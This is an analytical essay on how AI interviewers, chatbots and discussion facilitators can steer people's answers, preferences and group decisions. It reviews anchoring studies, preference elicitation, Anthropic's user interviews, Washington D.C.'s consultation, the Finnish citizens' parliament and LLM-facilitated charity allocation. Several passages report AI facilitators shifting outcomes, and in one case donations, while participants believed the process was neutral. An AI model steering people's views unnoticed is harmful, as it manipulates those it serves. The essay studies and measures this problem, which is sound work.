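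When a specialist gives a range of 28 to 34, the model can acknowledge it neutrally by saying "Thank you, I've recorded 28 to 34." This shows that the model has registered the answer and lets the specialist correct a mistake. Replying "That's a sensible range" would signal approval, and "So demand is stable" would state a firmer conclusion than the specialist gave. If a respondent reveals something painful, the model can acknowledge that it was hard to talk about without endorsing their account of who was to blame.

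### When challenging every answer steers people too

Organisers might try to prevent sycophancy by telling the model to challenge everything. That could help an overconfident expert but harm a well-calibrated one. Suppose each challenge makes experts widen their 90% ranges by half, and their errors follow a bell curve. An expert whose ranges contained the true value 65% of the time will now have ranges that contain it 84% of the time, which is closer to 90%. An expert whose ranges already contained it 90% of the time will now have needlessly wide ranges that contain it almost 99% of the time.

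Challenges can also move opinions in one direction. In the study by Naveed and Fain, the version of GPT-5.4 mini that put accuracy first made people less confident in 14% of its discussions, compared with 4% for the default version. The accuracy-first version also moved people towards disagreeing with the policies under discussion, such as a ban on single-use plastics. A model that always argues the other side will lower support for a popular policy because most people it talks to begin in favour.

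Asking the model to present several perspectives doesn't avoid this problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines a neutral chatbot as one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. That may suit a discussion, but in an interview each perspective may introduce a consideration the respondent hadn't thought of.

If the model challenges only the answers it rates as doubtful, respondents can work out its view. Suppose an expert estimates 30, the model challenges the figure, the expert raises it to 40, and the model replies "Thank you". The expert has learned that the model rates 40 as more plausible than 30. The organisers can avoid this by deciding in advance which answers the model will challenge, and by having it ask every expert for one reason the true value might be higher and one reason it might be lower,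 in random order.

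## Interviewing people about preferences and values

If a model talks the hospital's specialist into too narrow a range, researchers can discover the mistake from next year's patient numbers, but they have no such count to check if it talks a resident into wanting a new park. Whether the model did anything wrong in the resident's case depends partly on whether the resident had a preference about parks before the interview.

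People may often have no preference on a question until an interviewer asks it. One view, associated with the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, is that people construct many of their preferences while answering.

### Arbitrary numbers and the price of a keyboard

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they asked whether the student would buy it for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most the student would pay. A random procedure could turn either answer into a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer carefully.

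The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest numbers offered $16. Yet more than 95% of all students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seem to have known which product they preferred, but not what either was worth to them in dollars.

In a second experiment, 132 people at MIT heard a loud, high-pitched tone and then said how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. Some first considered whether they would do so for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The 10-cent group demanded an average of 40 cents per sound, and the 50-cent group 60 cents.

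Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine has no firm answer to an offer at $25. If they happen to say yes, they will price a better bottle above $25 to stay consistent. Their later answers then look orderly, although the first could just as easily have been no. An early yes could influence the rest of an interview in the same way.

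The size of the effect is in doubt, however. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports similar experiments in a laboratory at UCLA. When 79 students set selling prices, those with the highest random numbers asked $47 for a keyboard and those with the lowest asked $39. The correlation between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 across six products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. When other students stated buying prices, as participants in the original study had, the correlations were close to zero.

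Maniadis later helped combine 53 such studies, which together showed a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. Random numbers had less influence than non-random ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader review, also found evidence that the effect is smaller, or absent, when the numbers are random. This is only partly reassuring, because interviewers seldom mention random numbers. A resident asked about a $50 tax may assume that $50 is a normal amount, much as an expert may treat a number in a question as a hint about the facts.

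### Whether people discover their preferences

Others hold that people do have preferences about most things that matter to them, and discover them through thought and experience. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a similar defence of standard economics, in which an average person with enough experience has fairly fixed preferences for ordinary goods. Perhaps the business students had never bought a cordless keyboard and were guessing at its price. The noise experiment is harder to explain by inexperience, since people heard the sound repeatedly and the influence of the first number didn't fade.

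If people already have preferences before the interview, an interviewer that talks someone into an answer has made an error. The person should drift back towards their real preference as they gain experience, and two good interviewers should get roughly the same answer from them. A persuasive interviewer might even help by talking someone out of a confusion.

If the interview constructs the preference, two good interviewers may get different answers and both report them accurately. The answer may also last, because the person treats it as a precedent. The interview is still open to criticism if the interviewer mentioned only the park's benefits, or if whoever paid for the interview wanted the park built. Those criticisms are about how the interviewer got the answer, so comparing the answer with an earlier preference can't settle them.

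In the keyboard experiment, students ranked the products consistently even though the prices they gave varied widely, so organisers could ask residents to choose between a park and a library before asking how much tax they would pay for either. Asking in this order may not help much with hard choices, though. Most people can see that a keyboard costs more than a trackball, but neither a park nor a library is obviously worth more.

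### Generative elicitation of preferences

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used a model to find out how someone would want a piece of software to behave, a method they call generative active task elicitation. A 2023 release of GPT-4 received a short description of the subject and the conversation so far, then wrote the next question. One version of the interviewer made up examples for the person to judge, such as an article they might want to read. Another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third asked open-ended ones. People could answer at whatever length they liked.

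After five minutes the interview ended, and GPT-4 used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases. The person judged the same cases independently. If GPT-4 had given a probability of 0.8 to "yes", it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The aim is to make this quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,C(s)+\beta\,A(f,\hat f(s))\big]$$

Here $s$ is the transcript and $C(s)$ is the time and effort the person spent. The function $f$ gives the person's own judgement of each case, $\hat f(s)$ gives the model's prediction, and $A$ measures the gap between them. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of effort and accuracy.

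The 388 participants answered questions about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In most comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than a paragraph in which people described their preferences. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on all three subjects, although the difference on stealing bread could be due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

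For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Perhaps they had forgotten about universities and the example revealed a preference they already had, or perhaps they had no rule until somebody asked for one.

The formula treats $f$ as fixed, but an interview can also close the gap by changing $f$ in a way that makes the person easier to predict. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing people GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had only written a paragraph. Similar shares of the two groups said yes to each test case, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences. But each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject, so the comparison could easily miss a ten-point shift on a single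 case. It would also miss an interviewer that pushed some people towards yes and equally many towards no.

Li and colleagues suggested that later systems could choose questions by measuring their own uncertainty. Choudhury and colleagues did this in 2025 with BED-LLM, which improved less on film preferences than on guessing animals. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* found in 2026 that reading a full interview barely helped GPT-5 predict answers to moral dilemmas. The earlier moral task may have been easier because the interview and the test were both about stealing bread.

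### Turning an account of a choice into a written value

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used interviews to decide which values a chatbot should follow. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three requests that a chatbot might receive. The requests came from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

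The researchers use "value" to mean something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend will check that it is open, but only as a means to an end. If they also look for a place that allows an intimate conversation, that may reflect a value.

GPT-4 conducted the interview in text:

1. It asked what a chatbot should consider when answering the request.
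2. It asked what the person pays attention to when they make similar choices themselves. If they replied with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect.
3. If they were stuck, it could ask about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it.
4. It checked that the things they had listed mattered for their own sake.
5. A separate set of instructions turned the list into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a few things to attend to.
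6. The person edited the card until they were satisfied.

Participants then helped to rank the values. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers linked the two values and recorded the second as wiser in that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. Each participant typically took 15 minutes to complete the whole process.

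Ninety-seven per cent of participants arrived at a card, including people who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph. People whose first message sounded ideological were as likely as others to say their values expressed what they cared about.

The interview may have found what lay behind the slogans, or it may have replaced them with something milder. A person who thinks abortion is murder could sincerely approve a card about helping the girl find older people to advise her without changing their mind about abortion. The card leaves out that belief because the definition of a value excludes political positions. A company that trained a chatbot on the cards might see agreement where people still disagreed about what the girl should do.

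The stories persuade more directly, since the researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that measuring this needs more work. One way to measure it would be to write each story in both directions, with the two values in opposite order. If readers thought the character had become wiser in both versions, they would be responding to the storytelling.

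### What approval of a summary can prove

Someone may approve a card because they recognise their own view in it or just because they like how it reads. Few people would reject a card that credited them with humility or honesty. In the NORC chatbot survey, people accepted categories that human coders thought didn't fit. People probably find it even harder to reject a card they helped write.

One result from the values study is worrying in this respect. The researchers showed people cards from other participants and asked which would be wise to apply to the request they had chosen. People selected 38.2% of the cards that came from interviews about the same request and 38.3% of those from interviews about a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply widely. But it is also what one would expect if people picked cards that sounded wise without considering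 the request closely. (The system had chosen cards similar to each person's own, which may explain some of the match.)

A test of approval needs cards that people ought to reject. Suppose researchers show each person one card, with an even chance that it is their own or that the model wrote it from a stranger's interview and it expresses a different value. If 89% approve their own card and 80% approve a stranger's, the probability that an approved card belongs to the person is

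$$\frac{0.89}{0.89+0.80}\approx 0.53$$

which is hardly better than a coin toss. If only 20% approve a stranger's card, the probability is 82%, and approval tells the researchers much more.

They could also have two models write cards from the same transcript, with one version leaving out a condition the person had insisted on. People who recognise their own view should notice the omission whichever model wrote the card, while those going along with fluent wording will tend to approve both.

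A month later, the researchers could ask people to say in their own words what matters in that situation, before showing them any card. If people no longer mention the ideas on the card, they probably approved it without holding the view for long. If they still mention them, the result is harder to interpret, because constructed preferences can also last under Ariely and colleagues' explanation. Randomly assigning people to different interviewing models at the start would help, because if the groups still differed a month later by more than chance would explain, the interviewers must have caused some of the difference.

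### Anthropic's interviews with professionals and users

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, had a version of Claude interview 1,250 people for 10 to 15 minutes each about using AI at work. Of these, 1,000 came from a general range of occupations, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative professions. Claude drafted the interview plan, which human researchers edited, and later helped to analyse the transcripts. Anthropic said the interviews were partly meant to help it develop better products.

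The interviewer's instructions included the researchers' hypotheses about each group, which may have led it to follow up more on answers that fit those hypotheses. Anthropic released the transcripts, with participants' consent, so outsiders can check for this.

The study also shows that people's accounts of their own behaviour can differ from other evidence. In the interviews, 65% of people described AI mainly as a collaborator and 35% as something that did tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of Claude conversations, the split was 47% to 49%. People may have overstated how much they collaborate, but Anthropic also points out that the samples differed and that users may rework Claude's output after the chat. The interview figures are also percentages of people, while the conversation figures are percentages of tasks.

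In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a personal Claude account to take an interview, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did so within a week. According to its report *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand". Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer then asked what achieving this would make possible, some of them talked about their lives outside work. The report concludes that a wish to automate emails "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family".

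"In actuality" implies that the follow-up question uncovered the real wish. It may have, and that would be useful to a product designer. But if an interviewer keeps asking what something is for, many people will eventually mention their family, whatever they first said they wanted. The answer to the follow-up question affects the published results because Claude assigned each person to a single main category, such as "professional excellence" (18.8%) or "time freedom" (11.1%). Asking only a random half of the users the follow-up question would have shown how many people it moved between categories.

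The respondents were also existing Claude users who chose to talk to it, so the finding that 81% had seen AI take a step towards their vision is weak evidence about the general public. Respondents did criticise AI, and 26.7% worried that it was unreliable. Still, the company that sold Claude also wrote the questions, supplied the interviewer and classified the answers.

For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare one person's answers across studies. This could help researchers check what people say against what they do. It would also give the company a better idea of what its customers want, though that idea would reflect any influence its interviewer has on their answers.

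### A public consultation in Washington

In July 2025, the technology office of Washington, D.C. (OCTO) began using DELIBERATION.IO, a platform from researchers at Stanford and MIT. In one of its tools, a "Socratic dialogue", a language model asks people questions to help them reflect on their opinions. In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) describe the platform's AI tools as facilitating conversations without directing them.

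The dialogue nevertheless changes what people say they think. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments on the platform with 5,000 participants in total. In the second, people with extreme positions on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification became more moderate after a Socratic dialogue than after an AI had only corrected their grammar. They also donated more to the other side. Only some of the effects lasted a month. After the Ohio State interviews, by contrast, people's opinions became slightly more extreme, so probing doesn't always push opinions in the same direction.

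The effects were concentrated among people who started out less confident, as one would expect if they were still forming their opinions. People felt equally in control whichever AI tool they had used, although only the Socratic dialogue had this moderating effect. A feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that an interviewer did not influence someone's opinion, and ratings of fairness may be no better. In a pilot study that Pei and colleagues describe, people found a process more legitimate when it showed them comments close to their own view first and opposing ones later than when the order was random.

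Washington's own results can't show whether the dialogue influenced residents. More than 100 people took part in a public session on 15 July, and OCTO's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025) combines their views from group discussions and the online platform. StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* reports that the platform doesn't verify where participants live. The city's chief technology officer defended this because he also wanted to hear from commuters. Over the following months, the central question was how much the city government should be "involved in supporting AI innovation". With that wording, support is the starting point and people decide how much they want.

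OCTO's main finding was that residents wanted a single, smart way to reach all government services. OCTO said this feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in the city's web portals. Residents may well want better portals, but a session about AI couldn't show whether they would rather have spent the money on something else, such as buses.

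## Human and automated moderators in deliberative polls

The people at Washington's public session chose to come, so their views may not have been typical of the city. A deliberative poll starts with a random sample instead. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, introduced the method in the 1990s.

In November 2023, Finnish researchers and the country's parliament organised one called the citizens' parliament. The official report, by Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, describes the stages:

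1. The organisers invited 30,000 randomly chosen people, and 2,333 volunteered. From these they drew a sample that roughly matched the population by sex, age, education, language and region, and 671 people took part.
2. Participants answered three surveys. A week before the event they received a briefing with facts and arguments for and against each proposal.
3. Over a weekend, groups of about ten discussed four proposals: a trial of supervised rooms for drug users, legal cannabis, a guarantee of reasonable fuel prices, and the abolition of a tax on diesel vehicles.
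4. The groups wrote questions for panels of experts, each meant to include a neutral expert, a supporter and an opponent.
5. Participants answered a final survey, which the researchers compared with the earlier ones.

Nobody has to agree with anyone else, and the result is the average of the private answers in the last survey.

### What a moderator controls

A moderator influences who speaks and for how long, which arguments come up, and when the group moves on. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises Stanford's guidelines for human moderators, which forbid them to express opinions, add outside information, correct false statements or call for a show of hands. The Finnish moderators had four training sessions and were to step in only if the conversation stopped, or if someone dominated it, stayed silent or was disrespectful.

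A moderator can follow these rules and still influence the discussion, for example by moving on right after someone attacks the diesel tax, before anyone can defend it.

Many moderators don't try to be neutral. One of the two researchers behind the next experiment had attended public budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators interrupted people, shouted and made threats to get the outcome they wanted.

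### Moderators who take sides

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested a much milder kind of partisanship on 107 Yale students. In 2007 the students discussed two real decisions about their coursework in 24 groups of four to six, and the vote bound the whole class. They didn't know they were in an experiment. The first decision was whether to write three short papers, or one short paper and a longer final one.

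Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned moderators of 15-minute group discussions to read neutral statements or to argue for one of the options. Each group's moderator read out three statements, at the start, middle and end of the discussion. The partisan moderators also nodded at students who agreed with them and shook their heads at those who didn't. They could do nothing else, and told the researchers that they felt paralysed by the script.

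In the neutral groups, 83% of students voted for the three short papers and 17% for the longer one. Support for the short papers was 14 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for them, and support for the longer paper was 20.5 points higher when the moderator argued for it.

These are large effects for three short speeches, but the estimates are shaky. If the three conditions were about equal in size, each student's vote counted for nearly three percentage points. Support for the short papers was already so high that it could rise by at most 17 points. The 14-point effect could be chance, and it halves once the analysis accounts for students' prior preferences. The 20.5-point effect is more robust, but it grows to an implausible 57 points in the model with the most controls.

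Spada and Vreeland also treated the 107 votes as independent because they had formed the groups at random. But students who have just argued with each other for 15 minutes may well vote alike. If group membership explained 30% of the variance in votes, the design effect for groups of 4.5 would be $1 + 3.5 \times 0.3 \approx 2.05$. The test statistic for the 20.5-point effect would fall from 2.5 to about 1.75, below the usual threshold of roughly 2.

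The second discussion, about exams, makes chance a less likely explanation. In the neutral groups, 94% of students preferred the same option, so moderators who argued for it had little room to increase support. Where the moderator argued against it, support was about 20 points lower.

Another of Spada and Vreeland's results matters more for automated moderation. They randomly gave some groups a strict rule that nobody could speak for more than a minute at a time, or speak twice before everyone had had a chance to speak. In the first discussion, this rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, almost as much as a partisan moderator did. In the second, it seemed to raise support by 8 points, but that could be chance. Equal speaking time is fair, but it may still change the outcome because it gives a small minority more of the conversation than it would otherwise get.

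Spada and Vreeland also describe a study by Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu of a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The moderators were civil society leaders and public officials, and some led several randomly assigned groups. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and groups tended to move towards their moderator's own view. The researchers recorded the moderators' views a week after the discussions, so some moderators may have adopted their groups' opinions, but this probably explains little of the pattern.

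A third sounds enormous next to survey interviewers, who typically account for less than 2% of the variance in answers. But individual differences partly cancel when people's answers are averaged over a group, and the moderator's influence doesn't. Suppose moderators explain just 5% of the variance in individual answers. In groups of ten, their share of the variance in group averages would be

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95/10} \approx 0.34$$

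which is also about a third. So each person may have felt only a slight push, and the moderator could still have had a large effect on what the group reported.

Moderators who keep their opinions to themselves may influence participants' policy views less. Spada and Vreeland cite another experiment in which neither active nor passive moderators gave opinions, and participants' policy views did not differ reliably between the two kinds of groups.

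### How Stanford's platform moderates

In December 2022, Stanford's online platform hosted a poll on bullying in virtual worlds with 7,863 participants in 32 countries. Their discussions were scheduled to total 1,736 hours across all groups, and human moderators would have had to lead every hour. By the end of 2025, more than 30,000 people had used the platform.

Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes an early version of the automated moderator, and Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, describe how the current version works. The table compares the automated moderator with a human one.

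| Decision | Human moderator | Stanford's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Encourages quiet people and restrains talkative ones | People join a queue, and quiet people get a private prompt |
| For how long | Judges when someone has had enough time | Cuts speakers off at a limit, which was 45 seconds in 2020 |
| Which arguments come up | Tries to get both sides a hearing | Displays arguments the organisers have approved, and prompts people to discuss neglected ones |
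| When to move on | Uses judgement | Follows a timed agenda and polls the group |
| What to do about abuse | Steps in | Scores the transcript for offensive language, then leaves the decision to the group or a human supervisor |

The platform mostly applies fixed rules, and calling it a chatbot is misleading because it has no moderator character, doesn't summarise the discussion and takes no position on it. In 2020 it used separate Google tools to transcribe speech and score it for offensiveness. Gelauff and colleagues say that it now also uses "natural language processing" to work out which approved arguments a group has neglected, a term that covers many techniques and needn't mean a large language model. The Finnish report calls the version used there an algorithm. None of these descriptions mentions a language model leading the conversation or composing its own questions, so the Finnish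 results are only indirect evidence about moderators that do.

The automated moderator in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) raises arguments that a group hasn't considered. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that groups can think a discussion went better even while the facilitator measurably steers them.

Fixed rules can also steer a discussion, because whoever writes the list of approved arguments decides what the platform will count as neglected. If people have barely discussed an argument because it is weak, a prompt gives it more time than they would have chosen. The rest of the group doesn't see the prompt, so the argument seems to be the speaker's own idea. When a human moderator asks aloud whether anyone has thought about rural drivers, everyone knows the idea came from the moderator.

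The designers tried to make the rules visible. They tested a queue that gave some people priority to even out speaking time, but people preferred a simple queue they could understand, even though it was slightly less equal.

### The Finnish comparison

The citizens' parliament is the best available comparison of the platform with human moderators. The organisers randomly assigned 237 participants to the platform, 234 to human-moderated video calls, and 200 to human-moderated face-to-face groups in a Helsinki hotel. The same team of more than 20 moderators led the video and face-to-face groups.

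In the conference abstract *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund report that opinions moved in the same direction in all three formats, to slightly different degrees, and conclude that the format "did not affect the outcomes". Gelauff and colleagues say the full study was still under review in October 2026. The most detailed public figures appear to be averages that Jäske (2024), one of the researchers, presented two months after the event, before the team had finished its analysis. The table shows average support before and after, on a scale from 0 to 10.

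| Proposal | Platform | Human, online | Human, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of rooms for drug users | 5.5 to 6.2 | 5.4 to 5.9 | 5.7 to 6.7 |
| Legal cannabis | 4.1 to 5.4 | 4.0 to 5.0 | 4.1 to 5.6 |
| Reasonable fuel prices | 7.5 to 7.1 | 7.3 to 5.9 | 7.0 to 5.2 |
| No tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 5.0 | 6.0 to 4.2 |

On the two drug questions, groups on the automated platform moved about as much as the others. On fuel prices they moved much less. Support fell by 0.4 points on the platform, compared with 1.4 with a human moderator online and 1.8 face to face, and Jäske's slides list the automated groups as an exception to the fall in support.

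The slides don't show how much individual changes varied, so judging whether the one-point gap between the two online formats could be due to chance requires assumptions. If the changes had a standard deviation of 3 points and group membership explained a tenth of their variance, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.38. The gap would then be 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence is weaker because this is one of several comparisons.

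It's unclear why the platform's groups moved less. Jäske found fuel tax a technical and difficult subject, and a human moderator may be better at keeping a difficult conversation going. Perhaps the human moderators, who worked in both of the other formats, unintentionally pushed people away from cheap fuel. The two online formats also used different software, so the queue or the time limit could be responsible. The Yale result doesn't help much, since the strict rule there favoured the less popular side, and the sceptics were the less popular side on fuel prices.

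Overall support for abolishing the diesel tax fell to 4.9, and Grönlund and colleagues concluded that the proposal had lost its majority. The average in the platform's groups was still 5.5, above the midpoint. If Finland had used only the platform, the researchers might have told parliament's finance committee that the proposal was still popular.

People learned in all three formats. The share of factual questions they got right rose from 31% to 51% on the platform, from 32% to 58% with a human moderator online, and from 30% to 54% face to face. But everyone had a briefing that contained the answers to six of the eight questions, so this is a weak test of the moderator.

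Participants liked the automated platform least. On the platform, 83% were very or fairly satisfied with the event, compared with 93% online with a human moderator and 95% face to face. People on the platform also felt less listened to and less able to say what they really thought, and they rated its moderation the least even-handed of the three.

In *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Lovio quotes Herne, who found the results particularly promising because automated discussion costs considerably less. The lower cost is a good reason to use automated discussion if the alternative is no deliberation at all. Gelauff and colleagues report that a trial in Nepal with an audio-only version of the platform had mostly similar findings, but the Nepal study was also under review.

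### Why similar averages do not prove neutrality

A study that finds no clear difference has not shown that there is none. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, an earlier abstract of the Finnish study, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues predicted that opinion change would not differ between the formats. (Fishkin and his co-author Alice Siu helped to create the platform.) A small or noisy study can seem to confirm such a prediction even if the formats do differ. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example half a point, and then check whether the data rule out a difference that large.

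Even identical averages would leave open whether either moderator was neutral. Suppose a discussion with no influence from the moderator would change average support by $d$. The platform adds a push of $a$, and the human moderators add an average push of $b$. The comparison measures

$$(d + a) - (d + b) = a - b$$

so equal averages show that the two pushes are equal, and both could be large. That is quite possible here, because the platform's designers modelled it on the guidelines for human moderators. If those guidelines favour one side, perhaps by giving a weak case as much time as a strong one, both formats will favour it. The briefing and the experts were also the same for everyone, and any slant in them is part of $d$.

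An average can also hide changes in how groups differ from each other. Suppose half the groups consist mostly of motorists, whose support for cheaper fuel averages 7, and the other half mostly of cyclists, who average 3. The platform prompts each group to discuss the arguments it has neglected. The motorists have mostly neglected arguments about climate, and the cyclists mostly those about the cost of living in the countryside. The motorists' average falls to 6 and the cyclists' rises to 4. Human moderators let each group follow its own interests, and nobody's support changes. The overall average is 5 in both formats, but the platform has halved the gap between the groups.

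*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to well-reasoned arguments that people take up selectively, and warns that standard measures of polarisation may miss the resulting changes in individuals' opinions.

Researchers can compare the groups of different human moderators, as in São Tomé. The Finnish organisers assigned people to groups at random, so their data would allow the same comparison, though each moderator led only a few groups. The platform applied one set of rules to all its groups, so the organisers would have to vary the rules to learn their effects, for instance by switching off the prompts about neglected arguments in a random half of the groups.

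### Who agrees to take part

The Finnish organisers assigned the formats by lottery among people who were taking part anyway. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whether an automated moderator would discourage people from accepting the invitation.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025 about hypothetical deliberations. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, three done by AI and three by people. After each description, they rated their interest in joining the deliberation. Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a small effect given the mean of 3.95 and standard deviation of 1.98. Respondents also expected the discussion to be of lower quality with AI.

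The drop in interest was larger for people who thought AI was riskier, growing by 0.13 points for each additional point on a scale of perceived AI risk. An otherwise average person who scored two points above average on that scale would lose 0.56 points of interest, while one who scored two points below would lose only 0.04.

Suppose half the public is wary of AI, and 8% of the people invited from each half agree to take part when the moderator is human, about the rate at which Finns volunteered. Suppose also that an automated moderator lowers the rate to 6% among the wary but leaves it unchanged among the others. The wary would then make up 43% of participants instead of 50%. If 70% of the wary and 40% of the others want strict rules for AI, support for such rules among participants before discussion would be 53% instead of 55%.

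This error is small, but inviting more people won't remove it. Matching the sample to the population by age, sex and education may not help, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the divide over AI doesn't follow the usual social divides. The problem is worst when the topic is AI itself, and Stanford's platform has hosted polls on AI regulation, AI agents and AI in schools.

The survey measured only stated interest, and people might react less to a queue and a timer than to "AI". They may also mind an AI facilitator less once they have used one. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups with a GPT-4o facilitator shared more information, with little harm to how they felt about the task or each other. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have had that experience. Organisers could measure the effect on acceptance by telling a random half of invitees that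 the moderator will be automated and the other half that it will be human, then comparing who accepts. They could also ask about attitudes to AI in the first survey and give wary participants more weight if too few of them turn up.

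## Language models that summarise and guide group discussions

Stanford's platform manages turns and displays arguments, but it doesn't summarise what people have said. Facilitators built on large language models usually write summaries, so they add their own text to the discussion.

Suppose five residents are discussing whether to close their high street to cars. One is in favour, and a second would agree if the buses ran later. Two are shopkeepers who object because of deliveries, and the fifth is undecided. A language model summarises the discussion as "Most of you are open to closing the street, with some concerns about deliveries."

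That summary has changed the discussion, although nothing in it is plainly false. The model left out the point about buses and put the support before the objections. It reworded a condition as openness and two objections as "concerns". It also repeated the point about deliveries, so the group has now read that point three times and the one about buses only once. The next person to type will probably respond to the summary rather than to the five opinions it was based on.

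The mediator in a Delphi study has similar influence between rounds. In a live chat, though, a model may post a summary every minute, and people have only seconds to notice a mistake before the conversation moves on.

### The charity experiments

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two experiments from November 2025 in which groups of three decided how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. There were 879 participants, counting twice the 33 people who took part twice.

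Each group did three rounds, and each round covered three of the charities. Members first split a budget among them privately, then discussed the split in a text chat for five minutes, then split the budget privately again. Groups whose members' final splits were more alike had more influence over the real donations, so everyone had a reason to agree.

The first experiment (204 participants) compared three models given the same short instructions. The second (675 participants) compared two versions of a Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitator and a condition with no facilitator, and every group tried all three conditions in random order. One version summarised what people had said. The other, which the researchers call principles-based, stepped in when it detected one of six problems, such as a silent member or quick agreement without reasons. Both versions had instructions not to introduce their own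 ideas. The table shows averages per discussion from the second experiment.

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus (0 to 100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
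| Felt heard and understood (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The differences in consensus could be due to chance. A facilitator also had little room to increase consensus, since at least half the groups without one ended in complete agreement. Participation was no more equal with a facilitator, and the summarising facilitator wrote more than all three people combined.

Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because quiet members didn't contribute a larger share and participants didn't feel more heard. The researchers also conclude that participants trusted the process more when the facilitator influenced the outcome. This conclusion is harder to accept, because they didn't ask participants to rate their trust, and satisfaction averaged 4.5 in all three conditions.

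In the first experiment, people preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku as facilitators. Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words in five minutes, compared with 226 for Haiku. But consensus rose by 28 points in Haiku's groups, 26 in Gemini's and 17 in GPT-5 mini's, so people's preferences were a poor guide to how much a facilitator increased consensus.

### Whether the facilitators moved money

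One result in the second experiment looks like steering. The Global Fund for Women, which invests in women-led organisations, received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. Parisi and colleagues report p-values below 0.001.

They describe this analysis as exploratory, and they didn't choose the sample size for it. They compared two averages at a time using Welch's t-test, and they report no correction for multiple comparisons and no adjustment for clustering. How much clustering matters here depends on whether they compared groups or individuals.

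Each group saw each charity once, so about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women in each condition. Nine charities and two strategies make 18 comparisons. If the researchers compared group averages, a p-value below 0.001 would remain significant even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which would set the threshold at $0.05/18 \approx 0.003$.

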